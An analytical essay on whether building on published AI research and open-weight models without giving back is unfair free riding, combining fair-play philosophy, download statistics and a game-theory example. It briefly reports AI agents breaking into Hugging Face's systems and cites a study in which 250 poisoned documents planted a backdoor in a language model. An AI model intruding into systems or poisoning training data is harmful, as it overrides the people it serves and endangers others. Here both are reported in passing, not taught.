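# Free riding and reciprocity in the use of published AI safety research and released model weights

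## What do AI developers give away, and what would it mean to free ride on it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell some of what they make and give some of it away. They publish research on how their systems fail and how they trained them, and some release entire models for anyone to download. Other companies, including direct rivals, build on this material, often without paying or publishing anything themselves. Economists and philosophers call it free riding when someone benefits from a costly thing that others produced but bears none of the cost. Calling something free riding does not settle whether it is wrong.

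Most of the material concerns large language models, programs that produce text and computer code. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is good enough. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable models of their time. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as closed models, which customers can use only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

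Developers who release a model's weights may still withhold a good deal of information about it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A few developers release more, such as Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute that publishes training data along with its weights.

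### Three kinds of shared work

A published safety finding is a piece of knowledge about how models behave or fail. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute found, for instance, that 250 poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to plant a hidden "backdoor" in a language model, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* recounts. The researchers needed time and computing power to train models on deliberately poisoned data, but others can learn the result in an hour of reading. A rival lab can then screen its own training data more strictly, and a saboteur can learn how few documents an attack can require.

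A described technique is a method for building or training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a well-known example, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they preferred. The cost of inventing a technique comes mostly from experiments, including failed ones that never reach a paper. To copy a technique, the recipient needs engineers to rebuild it, as well as a model and the computing power to apply it. Some techniques, including human feedback, are dual-use, meaning they make models safer and also more capable or easier to sell. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, by Hugging Face, the main platform on which developers share models and datasets, credits openly shared techniques with informing other AI organisations. It names ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team as the sources of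 many of the most popular papers on Hugging Face's site.

A file of weights is the finished product, and of everything developers give away, it has the widest gap between the cost of making it and the cost of copying it. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from the software analyst firm RedMonk, quotes Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, putting the developer's side bluntly in 2025: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Copying the weights takes only a download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

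Most people who hold a copy of K3 cannot run it. Mozilla's configuration for serving it to users lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run. Smaller models need fewer chips, and a compressed version of Inkling-Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, fits on one. A recipient with the hardware can do far more with weights than with a paper. It can use the model immediately, train it further on its own data (fine-tuning), remove the safeguards, or sell access to the result.

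Economists would describe all three kinds of shared work as nonrival, because one person's use leaves no less for others. A thousand labs can act on the finding about poisoned documents without making it less useful. An hour on an accelerator is rival, which is why running a model costs money even when the weights are free. A good is excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. Access to Claude is excludable, since Anthropic can refuse a customer or close an account.

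Publication ends that control, because a developer has no practical way to recall a file once strangers have copies. A licence, the legal terms that come with the file, partly restores the developer's power to exclude users. According to RedMonk, Alibaba released one size of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under the permissive Apache licence, which requires little of users beyond keeping the notices, but put commercial restrictions on a much larger version. A company that breaks those restrictions risks a lawsuit if Alibaba finds out. The threat is also uncertain, because most such licences rely on copyright, and no court has settled whether copyright covers weights. Findings and techniques have even less protection, because copyright covers a paper's wording but not its ideas, which anyone may use unless they are patented.

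### Free riding and reciprocity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the economic problem arises when each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, would probably lose more than it gained by contributing, and has little effect on how the others choose. Each then has reason not to contribute, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, nobody produces the good. If only some do, they benefit from what the rest produce. Only the second case is free riding in the strict sense, because a model has to be trained before anyone can free ride on it.

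Released weights meet these conditions to varying degrees. Nvidia sells the chips on which models run, so a free model that leads more people to buy chips may repay its cost. IBM sells consulting around its Granite models, and Alibaba and Google hope to draw customers to their cloud services. RedMonk concludes that open weights are a tactic and not a business model in themselves. Where the tactic works, the developer gains more from the release than it spends, and users who pay nothing do not threaten the supply. The classic free-rider problem is much more plausible for start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no chip sales or advertising revenue to support them, though Chinese state funds help.

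None of this shows that taking without paying is unfair. The encyclopedia treats when and why free riding is wrong as a separate question. Someone who reads by the light from a neighbour's window free rides in the economic sense, but hardly anyone would call that an injustice. A company that downloads a model under the Apache licence, keeps the notices and earns a fortune has done everything the terms required. Calling its conduct unfair free riding means claiming that it wronged the people who bore the cost, and that claim needs an argument about what makes taking wrongful.

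Reciprocity means making a fitting return for a benefit. It is direct when the return goes to the giver, as when a company that built on Qwen pays Alibaba or sends it a correction. It is indirect when the return goes to others in the same practice. For example, Thinking Machines offers Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Hugging Face (2026) notes in the spring edition of its *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the company built Tinker's range of models entirely on other developers' open weights. Thinking Machines later released its own Inkling models for anyone to download, which added to the models others could use, whether or not it paid the developers whose models it had used. Indirect returns are harder to audit because no one keeps an account between each giver and taker.

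### Who gives and who takes

Closed frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic make money mainly by selling access to models whose weights they keep private, though they also publish research. Open-weight developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Nvidia, IBM and (for some of its models) Meta in the United States.

Hosting companies run models on their own machines and charge others to use them, a business known as model as a service. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as examples, and observes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the bare cost of computing. This benefits customers but leaves hosts little margin to pay developers.

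Product companies build models into their products, such as the code editor Cursor, which supports both open and closed models. Academic and non-profit researchers need models whose internals they can examine, so they depend on open weights. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn figures, states that at the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones.

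One company often plays several of these roles. Google gives Gemma away and sells access to Gemini. Amazon earned money for years by hosting other companies' open models before it unveiled its own open-weight model, about a year after Garman's remark. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* relays the announcement from CNBC. Moonshot gave away Kimi K3, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused it of building K3 by distillation, meaning training on the outputs of one of Anthropic's closed models. RedMonk describes the American accusations of distillation as unsubstantiated.

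Hugging Face itself both helps AI developers and uses what they release. It stores nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of models and data for Ai2. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which they ran on their own servers.

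### How widely others reuse open-weight models

Hugging Face's spring report, published on 17 March 2026, says Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the platform over the preceding year, the largest share of any country. The Manhattan Institute cites the same report for an American share of 36.5%, though that number does not appear in the report's text. The Decoder, a German technology news site, reproduces a table for 2025 that shows a wider gap. The table covers only models in their first year after creation, with 44.2% of downloads going to Chinese models, 27.9% to American ones and 13.9% to models from individual users. American models have a larger share when older models are included, as one would expect given that the United States dominated the platform until a few years ago.

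Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a model. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, which inflates the counts, especially for small models, as Hugging Face acknowledges. Downloads are also very concentrated. The 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads, and roughly half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

Counts of derivatives come closer to measuring reuse. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning an existing model, merging it with another or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. Qwen leads by a wide margin, but the published counts differ widely. Hugging Face published one count in March. Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, quotes another from Hugging Face's August report, and 凤凰网 reports a figure from the autumn. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*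 (Rai, 2026) includes Alibaba's own count.

| Date in 2026 | Qwen derivatives | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | over 113,000 (over 200,000 with every model tagged Qwen) | Hugging Face |
| 14 August | 151,448 | Hugging Face, through Constellation Research |
| 15 August | over 300,000 | Alibaba, through Rai |
| 30 November | over 170,000 | Hugging Face, through 凤凰网 |

The August and November figures are consistent. Hugging Face observed 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, and fifteen more weeks at that pace would raise the August total to between 170,000 and 174,000. Alibaba's much higher number is probably based on a looser definition, such as the count by tags. For comparison, Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in August, and Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's.

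These counts are a biased measure of free riding, though, because they cover only derivatives that somebody posted in public, and posting one already gives a little back to others. The third-largest source of derivatives in August was Unsloth, a community account that compresses other developers' models and prepares them for fine-tuning. A company that adapts Qwen on its own servers and never publishes the result does not appear in the table.

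Licences help to explain the Chinese lead. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, against 29% of American models. These figures more likely come from the August report than from Hugging Face's spring report, because the spring report's text doesn't contain them and the Manhattan Institute prints them beside the August report's count of 151,448 derivatives.

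South Korea shows how fast a country's developers can come to rely on someone else's releases. Between January and August 2026, accounts based there published 1,845 models on Hugging Face. The Korea Times, citing a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, reports that 49.3% of these were built on Chinese models, up from 22% of new models in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023. Qwen alone was the base for 864 of them, while Korean models were the base for 14.9%.

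Wide use of a model does not always bring in much money. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models and measures the traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. UA.News reports that Chinese labs' models handled 73% of those tokens in the week to 3 December 2026, and American labs' models handled 19%. Yet providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Tom's Hardware. The two measurements are more than a year apart, and Chinese labs also sell some closed models, so the current split of revenue may be quite different.

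## When is taking a benefit without contributing unfair?

Philosophers who think free riding can wrong people usually appeal to a principle of fair play. They developed it to explain why citizens should obey the law and pay taxes, so their examples are mostly about villages, wells and neighbourhood committees. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise version in 1955. He argued that when several people run a joint enterprise under rules, and each gives up some freedom to keep them, those who have kept the rules have a right to expect anyone who benefited to keep them too.

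Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, gives the example of a farming village threatened by bandits. Some of the farmers organise a defence in which everyone takes turns as a sentry. On Hart's principle, a farmer who sleeps safely because others stand guard owes them a turn of his own.

### The conditions of fair play

The political philosopher John Rawls spelled out in 1964 when such a duty arises. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes his definition, which comes to five conditions:

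- The scheme is just and benefits the people in it.
- It produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
- Cooperating costs each person something, or at least restricts their freedom.
- Someone who knows that the others will cooperate could share the benefits without doing so.
- The person in question has accepted the benefits.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls reduced the conditions for a duty to contribute to two. The institution must be just, and the person must have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. He also stopped using this principle of fairness to explain why citizens should obey the state, because people cannot easily avoid what a state provides.

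Simmons doubts that free riding is unfair only when the benefit depends on nearly everyone cooperating. He imagines a town that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. Simmons thinks a resident who waters anyway takes unfair advantage of the neighbours who hold back, even though nobody loses anything. If he is right, free riding can be unfair without harming anyone. This matters for published research and released weights because one person's use of them leaves no less for others.

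Simmons also rejects the requirement that the scheme be just. He observes that partners in a crime can cheat one another, so fair play seems to apply even within an unjust scheme. The scheme's injustice may still be a strong reason to oppose it, and that reason can outweigh what its members owe each other.

Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, gives rules a larger role. In his view, a rule exists only if people recognise it and regard breaking it as grounds for criticism, so a widely shared habit is not enough. The rules also settle what counts as a fair return, much as the terms of a contract do. A passenger who skips the train fare and gives the same sum to charity has spent as much as the others, but has not played fair with them. Tosi adds that the other participants must have borne some burden. Otherwise, someone who gives nothing back may be ungrateful but is not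 unfair.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, your neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the neighbourhood with it. The organisers assign you and the 364 other adults one day a year each to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to take it, because you might prefer having no broadcasts at all to giving up a day for them.

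Nozick suggests amending the principle so that it applies only when the benefit is worth more to you than your share of the work. He does not think this is enough, because the person who enjoys the broadcasts least would still have to do as much as the enthusiasts. Simmons answers by making each person's share proportional to the benefit, so that an indifferent listener might owe an hour and an enthusiast a day and a half. Nozick's more basic objection is that people cannot create debts by pressing benefits on others. For example, a group that throws books into people's houses has no right to demand payment for them.

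Simmons replies that the principle covers people who accept a benefit, not those who merely receive one. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drag that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have received a benefit but not accepted it. To accept a benefit in Simmons's sense, you must either have tried to get it and succeeded, or have taken it willingly and knowingly.

Simmons describes a man called Jones, whose neighbours vote to dig a well after their tap water turns yellow. Jones loudly refuses to take part. Once the well is finished, he goes there every night and takes water that nobody will miss. Simmons concludes that Jones owes his share of the work, even though he never consented to the scheme, because he went out of his way to get the water.

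Simmons calls the well water a "readily available" benefit, one that people can easily do without. Police patrols are an "open" benefit, which residents can avoid only by moving away. Open benefits are much harder to accept, because the recipient has to think the benefit worth the contribution it requires and understand that it comes from a cooperative scheme, rather than seeing it as free. Simmons therefore excuses Willie, who enjoys his neighbours' tidy gardens but would rather live among weeds than spend his weekends gardening. Simmons admits that many people would call Willie a free rider, but says they are mistaken.

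Other philosophers think this excuses too many people. In 1982, Arneson proposed a principle for benefits that organisers cannot withhold from anyone in the group. It applies when the benefit is worth its cost to each recipient, the burdens are fairly divided, and private rewards could not attract enough voluntary help. Each recipient must also have accepted the benefit voluntarily, unless it is a kind that nobody could accept or refuse. Those who have done their share then have a right that the others do theirs. Cullity's 2025 entry on free riding in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence protects everyone if it protects anyone, so the builders cannot offer it only to those who want it. Nozick's neighbours, by contrast, could have sold their entertainment to willing listeners.

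The political theorist George Klosko also relaxes the requirement of acceptance, but only for goods people need for a satisfactory life, such as physical security. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, he argues that such goods can create obligations for people who never sought them, provided that the goods are worth their cost and that benefits and burdens are fairly distributed. If the provider could have withheld the good, he agrees with Simmons that a recipient has an obligation only if they sought it. In one of his cases, Beth will die without a kidney transplant but refuses one from a group whose members donate to each other. The doctors sedate her and operate anyway. Klosko thinks she owes the group nothing, even though it saved her life.

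He then changes the case so that Beth wants the kidney and refuses it only because she knows the doctors will ignore her refusal. Now she does owe something, because she refused in order to get the kidney without the obligation. Someone who refuses national defence likewise gives up nothing, since the army will protect them whatever they say. Klosko therefore asks anyone who claims not to want such a good how they would manage without it. Someone who has no answer probably wanted the good all along, though a committed pacifist might have one.

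### Cullity's account of unfair free riding

Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) begins with a town whose public transport relies on passengers to buy and cancel their own tickets. Someone who rides without paying is his standard example of an unfair free rider, and someone who sneaks into a private theatre seems unfair in the same way. Neither necessarily harms anyone, so Cullity asks what else could be wrong with what they do. Arneson's principle does not explain this, because a bus company or theatre could shut out people who do not pay.

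Cullity's own principle is that a person who benefits from a scheme acts unfairly by not meeting its requirements, if three conditions hold:

1. "The practice of participation in the scheme represents a net benefit for her."
2. Treating the requirements as obligatory, along with all others that fairness would require us to treat the same way, would not make practically everyone worse off.
3. "She is not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme."

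The first condition holds if a person would be better off receiving the benefits and contributing than doing neither. A poor resident who would rather have ordinary pavements than pay for immaculate ones does not meet it, even if the price is reasonable. Only benefits that the participants intended count. If fishermen clean up a lake and a neighbour finds treasure inside a healthier fish, the treasure does not affect what he owes. Unintended harms do count if the participants are morally responsible for them, for example if cleaning the lake for the fish makes the water unsafe for his family to drink.

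The second condition deals with cases like Nozick's. Cullity imagines leaving his shoes outside his newly carpeted house and finding in the morning that elves have repaired them and left a bill. He may refuse to pay, even though the work is worth the money, because if everyone had to pay for any useful work that others chose to do for them, trade would become so inefficient that almost everyone would be poorer. He would have to pay in a town where leaving your shoes outside is, by convention, a request to have them mended. Even a newcomer who had never heard of the convention would have to pay, because residents can choose whether to put their shoes out and the system works well for everyone.

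The third condition concerns schemes that are objectionable. Suppose several cement producers restrict their output to push up the price, and another producer sells as much as it can at the higher price. It free rides on their restraint in the economist's sense, but few people would say it treats them unfairly. Cullity mentions cartels as the usual example of free riding that need not be unfair. On his principle, a producer who refuses to cooperate because price-fixing cheats customers has a legitimate objection. The second condition probably excuses the producer too, since nearly everyone would pay higher prices if all such cartels could demand obedience.

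Refusing to contribute to a bad scheme can still be unfair. Cullity says that gangsters can treat each other unfairly within an extortion racket, because a gangster who cheats his associates is not objecting to extortion. Similarly, someone who joins a holiday time-share cannot fairly take the holiday and then refuse to pay on the grounds that the scheme overcharges other members. Cullity explains this by a wider convention that people who accept something at an advertised price will pay that price. Everyone benefits from this convention, including the person who breaks it.

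None of Cullity's three conditions requires the person to have accepted the benefit. He defends this with the example of a fisherman on a polluted lake. All the other fishermen agree to stop polluting and to pay towards a clean-up. This one refuses, saying he never asked for their help and is just carrying on as before. The fish become healthier but not more numerous, so he has no extra catch to throw back. Simmons would presumably excuse him, as he excuses Willie, but Cullity thinks he is as unfair as the fare evader.

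Cullity asks what taking the ride adds to the fare evader's unfairness. She intends to take a ride, but so does every passenger who pays. Her unfairness doesn't seem to depend on boarding with the intention not to pay, since it seems just as unfair if she expected to pay a conductor and decided not to only when none appeared. It doesn't help the fisherman to say that he would be happy for nobody to contribute. The fare evader could say the same, and in both cases the preference would be irrational, because they would lose something worth more to them than their contribution. Cullity argues that the unfairness lies in each relying on other people's willingness to pay while being unwilling to pay. In the encyclopedia, he puts the complaint by asking why the free rider has claimed a privilege that she relies on others not to take.

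The argument only works on people who already think fare evasion is unfair. Cullity later summarised it as a conditional that begins by supposing free riding is unfair. An opponent could also insist that taking and not paying are wrong in combination, even if neither intention is enough by itself. Cullity anticipates this and asks for an explanation of why the combination is wrong, which is reasonable but doesn't refute the objection. He concludes that the fisherman acts unfairly, but not that the other fishermen may force him to pay.

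### How people judge free riders

Both sides appeal to ordinary opinion about fairness, so evidence of that opinion is relevant. In *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas*, Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues (2009) asked 538 students at the University of Nottingham to judge a free rider in an imaginary game. The students were not playing the game, and no money depended on their answers.

In the game, two people each have 20 tokens. Each token a player keeps is worth £1, and each token put into a group project becomes £1.50, which the two share equally. Contributing a token therefore costs the giver 25p and gives the other player 75p. If both contribute everything, they each end up with £30, and if neither contributes, they each have £20. Person B always contributes nothing, while Person A contributes 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens. If A contributes all 20, A finishes with £15 and B with £35. The students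 rated B's morality in each case from −50 (extremely bad) to +50 (extremely good).

Cubitt and colleagues divided the students into four groups. Some read that the players chose at the same time, and others read that B saw A's choice before choosing. In half of the questionnaires, the players contributed their own tokens to the project ("give"). In the other half, all 40 tokens began in the project and each player could withdraw up to 20 ("take"). The possible payments were the same in both versions.

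The average ratings below follow from Cubitt and colleagues' regression results. They are for women, and men's ratings are one or two points lower.

| Person A's contribution | Same time, "give" | Same time, "take" | B saw A's choice, "give" | B saw A's choice, "take" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8 | −2 | +7 | +8 |
| 10 tokens | −19 | −11 | −28 | −18 |
| 20 tokens | −24 | −15 | −38 | −29 |

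The students blamed B more the more A had given, and most of all when B knew about it. They mildly approved when B contributed nothing after seeing A do the same, which Cubitt and colleagues call "ratting on a rat". When the players chose at the same time, about half of the students gave B the same rating whatever A did, which fits the view that people should not be blamed for things they could neither know nor control. When B knew A's choice, only about one in twenty did.

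The wording also affected students' judgments. They condemned B more for failing to give than for withdrawing everything, although the financial result was identical. Cubitt and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that students may have seen the 20 tokens in the "give" version as a gift that B ought to share. Whatever the explanation, judgments that change with the wording are an unreliable basis for a moral principle, which is a problem for anyone who argues from examples.

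The results fit fair play better than a simple concern with consequences, because the students cared about what the other person had sacrificed. They don't establish that people would harshly judge a company that builds on released weights, even though it most resembles the player who sees the other's choice first, since it knows what the developer has already given. The questionnaire described a group project and presented both players as potential contributors. It did not ask about someone who takes something its owner has offered to everybody. In addition, A always lost money by giving alone, whereas a developer that releases weights may gain from it.

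### Are published research and released weights gifts or part of a scheme?

Nozick's objection has little force against companies that use released weights, because they choose to obtain them. A company that builds on Qwen has looked for a model, compared Qwen with others and downloaded it, usually after someone has checked the licence. In Simmons's terms, the weights are readily available and the company has accepted them. It cannot complain, as the man in Nozick's public address example could, that others forced the benefit on it.

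Published findings and techniques are sometimes harder to avoid. An engineer may learn a technique at university or from a colleague without knowing who invented it, and she can hardly forget it when she changes jobs. Her new employer then benefits much as residents benefit from police patrols. A company that searches the literature for a method and builds it into a product is more like Jones taking water from the well.

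Companies that use published AI work have usually accepted the benefit, but fair play also requires a scheme, and much of what AI developers publish looks more like a gift. Cullity uses "scheme" broadly, for any practice which "confers benefits by making requirements of beneficiaries". Even on that definition, a company that has kept to a permissive licence such as Apache has not refused any contribution required of it. A developer that later complains that the company should have paid is in much the same position as the elves who sent a bill for work nobody had asked them to do.

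Tosi discusses an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a passer-by stops to enjoy a street musician and leaves without tipping. Dworkin says the passer-by may be selfish but violates no obligation. Tosi agrees, because we constantly benefit from things other people do and could not repay them all. The same seems true of a company that profits from a model released without conditions. It may owe the developer gratitude, which requires no set repayment, and credit, at least in the sense of not pretending to have built the model from scratch. Cullity separates the fare evader's deception from her free riding, and hiding the model's source would likewise be a separate wrong, whether or not the company owed a contribution.

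One could object that Cullity's central idea applies even without a scheme. A company that builds on Qwen but keeps its own weights secret enjoys a privilege that Alibaba had to give up for the company to build on Qwen. I find this the most tempting argument for calling such companies unfair.

But that privilege was never Alibaba's share of a common burden. Alibaba released the weights for its own commercial reasons and did not make the release depend on others doing the same. Cullity's second condition is another obstacle to a charge of unfairness. If every useful publication created an obligation for its users, any lab that read widely would owe something to thousands of authors, and open developers, who also read other people's papers, would owe as much as anyone.

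Several things could turn separate gifts into a cooperative scheme, most importantly a requirement that people can discover before they take the benefit. A copyleft licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same open terms. A company that distributes a modified version on closed terms takes the benefit but refuses the condition attached to it. Like the time-share member, it cannot accept the weights and later object that the terms were too demanding.

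An unwritten custom can also be enough, as the shoe-mending town shows, but only if it is a rule in Tosi's sense. Many people who fine-tune Qwen post the result on Hugging Face. This is a rule, rather than just a habit, only if they also think it is wrong to keep a version private and if newcomers can find this out.

Hart and Rawls had in mind a burden that several people share, so they would want more than a requirement. One developer's copyleft licence meets Cullity's definition of a scheme, but a group of developers who each release work under such terms is much closer to the farmers taking turns as sentries. Each person's share would also have to be reasonable. If Simmons is right that people owe in proportion to what they gain, a cloud company that earns millions from hosting a model should contribute far more than a student who uses it for a thesis.

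It also helps if members can see who is contributing. According to the encyclopedia's summary of political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research, groups that manage shared natural resources without state control or private ownership tend to succeed when members have reliable information, can communicate, value the resource and care about being known as people who reciprocate. They also need informal ways to monitor and punish each other, as well as leaders and trust from earlier successes. Frontier labs are few and can easily talk to each other. Monitoring would be harder, because a lab that trains its models in secret can use a published technique without anyone noticing.

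Suppose five labs agree to run an expensive safety test on each new model and publish the results, and announce that any lab using the results should do the same. A sixth lab studies every report, improves its own models and publishes nothing. Nozick would say it owes nothing, because it never agreed. Simmons would say it owes its share if it sought out the reports knowing about the arrangement. Cullity would agree with Simmons, provided that the sixth lab gains more from the arrangement than its own test would cost and has no legitimate moral objection. It might sincerely believe, for instance, that publishing the results helps attackers, but that objection would not excuse a lab that was only trying to save money.

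If the five labs had published separately and asked nothing of their readers, none of these philosophers would have grounds to call the sixth lab's conduct unfair, even if it did the same things. The five labs also could not create an obligation for everyone just by announcing one. A company that never reads the reports, and gains only because customers now trust AI products a little more, is in the same position as Nozick's neighbour with his window open.

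## Does uncompensated use reduce what gets published or released?

Labs may publish less if another lab studies their reports and publishes nothing, even if that lab wrongs nobody. Lawyers and economists have argued about this kind of response for decades in disputes over patents and copyright. They mostly agree that people who create information need some reward, but disagree about how large it has to be, and therefore about how much unpaid use producers can tolerate before they stop producing.

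### How much return does a producer need?

The conventional view is that unpaid use discourages production because investors expect competitors and customers to use the result without paying, and so invest too little in producing it. Frischmann (2009) describes this reasoning in *Spillovers Theory and Its Conceptual Boundaries*.

In *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding*, Lemley gives the example of a book. The author has to charge more than the cost of printing to earn back the cost of writing. Competitors don't bear the cost of writing, so they can charge less, and the price falls towards the cost of printing another copy. If this happened to most books, many authors would stop writing. A company that sells access to a downloaded model is in the same position as the competing printer, since it pays to run the model but not to train it.

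Patents and copyright limit uncompensated use by giving creators some control over copying. Lemley complains that courts and scholars have gone further and treated any unpaid benefit as something the creator ought to capture. Producers in other markets don't capture all the value they create. A reader who would pay $100 for *Hamlet* gets it for far less because publishers compete, and people who plant flowers in front of their houses cannot charge passers-by for looking. Lemley argues that producers will invest if they expect to cover their costs and make a reasonable profit, so free riding matters only when it pushes their returns below that level. For an AI developer, the costs would have to include failed training runs and abandoned studies, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed.

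A spillover is a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it. In *Spillovers* (2007), Lemley and Frischmann argue that society has to give innovators some incentive in advance but does not need to give them the whole benefit of an invention. In the 2006 draft, they also claimed there is good evidence that spillovers encourage innovation.

Frischmann adds that many spillovers do not affect what the producer does. Making recipients pay for these would transfer money without changing the producer's behavior, and it could discourage recipients from doing useful work of their own, especially work that mostly benefits other people. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed developers at SCB 10X, a Thai company that adapts open models to the Thai language and releases the results. A company that gives a Thai model away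 collects nothing from most of the people who benefit, so it could not afford a fee based on that benefit, and Thai speakers might go without the model.

The legal scholar Julie Cohen objected that this argument gives no definite standard for how much return is enough. Frischmann replies that policymakers may need a definite answer, but economics does not guarantee them one. The objection has some force for AI, because outsiders rarely know what return a lab needs to start a project. The conventional view has a problem with evidence too, because measurements of how far free riding distorts incentives are, as Frischmann notes, "hard to come by".

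### An invented example with five labs

Suppose five competing labs can each do one safety study a year. A study costs 10 and is worth 12 to the lab that does it. If the lab publishes, each of its four rivals gains 4, and the lab loses 1 per rival because each becomes a slightly stronger competitor. The table shows what a lab ends up with.

| The lab's choice | The other four withhold | The other four publish |
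|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 2 | 18 |
| Publish | −2 | 14 |

A lab gets 4 more by withholding than by publishing, whatever the other labs do. If the labs choose only once, they all withhold and get 2 each, although they would get 14 each if they all published.

In this example, the labs still do the research because a study is worth more to the lab that does it than it costs, but unpaid use stops them from publishing it. Forcing them to publish could make things worse. A lab that skipped its own study and read the other four labs' studies would get 16, which is more than the 14 it would get by contributing. Every lab would have the same reason to skip its study, so the labs would soon stop producing them.

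Voluntary sharing can survive if the labs face the same choice every year. Suppose each lab publishes as long as all the others have done so, and withholds permanently once any lab fails to publish. A lab that withholds gains 4 in the first year (18 instead of 14) but loses 12 in every later year (2 instead of 14).

Let *w* be the weight that a lab gives to next year's result compared with this year's. The year after that has a weight of *w*², and so on, so the later losses add up to 12*w*/(1 − *w*). Publishing is at least as good as withholding when this sum is at least 4, which requires *w* to be at least 0.25. The weight depends on how patient the lab is and how likely it thinks the arrangement is to last.

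This result depends heavily on how much publication hurts the author compared with how much it helps rivals. In this example, the minimum weight is the author's loss per rival divided by each rival's gain, or 1/4. If the author lost 3 per rival, the minimum would be 0.75, and if it lost 4, no amount of patience would be enough. Labs should therefore find it harder to share dual-use techniques, which help competitors sell better products, than findings that only make models safer.

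The labs also have to notice when one of them withholds. If a lab could hide it for an extra year, it would get 18 twice before the others reacted, and the minimum weight would rise to 0.5. The arrangement also fails if everyone knows which year will be the last. No lab would have a reason to publish in that year, so the threat to stop publishing then would not deter a lab from withholding the year before. By the same reasoning, no lab would publish in any earlier year.

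I also assumed that the labs are equally good at research. If a leading lab gained only 1 from each rival's study, it would get 2 when everyone published, the same as when everyone withholds, so the others could not pressure it to publish by threatening to withhold their own studies.

Each company that competes with the labs and reads the studies but never produces any adds another 1 to every author's loss. Four such companies would raise the minimum weight from 0.25 to 0.5, and twelve would leave the labs no better off sharing than withholding. Readers who do not compete, such as students, cause no loss, so even millions of them would not affect publication. This fits Lemley's view that the producer's loss matters more than the free rider's gain.

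Labs may also benefit from publishing in ways the example leaves out. If publishing a study attracted new staff or customers worth 5 to the lab, a lab that published alone would get 3, more than the 2 it would get by withholding. It would then publish without any promise from the others.

### Why developers release weights

Developers of open models describe many benefits of this kind. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. BAAI, a Chinese research institute, said openness helps it recruit people who might otherwise work in industry. A developer at SCB 10X said that if a company keeps its model private, "no one will know how good your model is." Meta wanted its Llama models to run on other companies' devices, from phones to medical equipment. The National Library of Norway and the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS felt they owed the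 public something in return for its funding.

People who use a model without paying can also help its developer improve the next one. A developer at Ai2 described how outside researchers studied "glitch tokens", rare pieces of text that make models fail in strange but repeatable ways. The researchers could test their explanation more easily on Ai2's models because Ai2 had published the training data. Their paper led Ai2 to work that improved its models.

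These interviews show that many developers have reasons to release models even if nobody pays. They provide less evidence about what would make a developer stop, because Linåker and colleagues spoke to people in projects that had chosen openness. Many of the projects were also non-profit or publicly funded, so their survival did not depend on selling access. One interviewer worked at Hugging Face, which ran or sponsored some of the projects.

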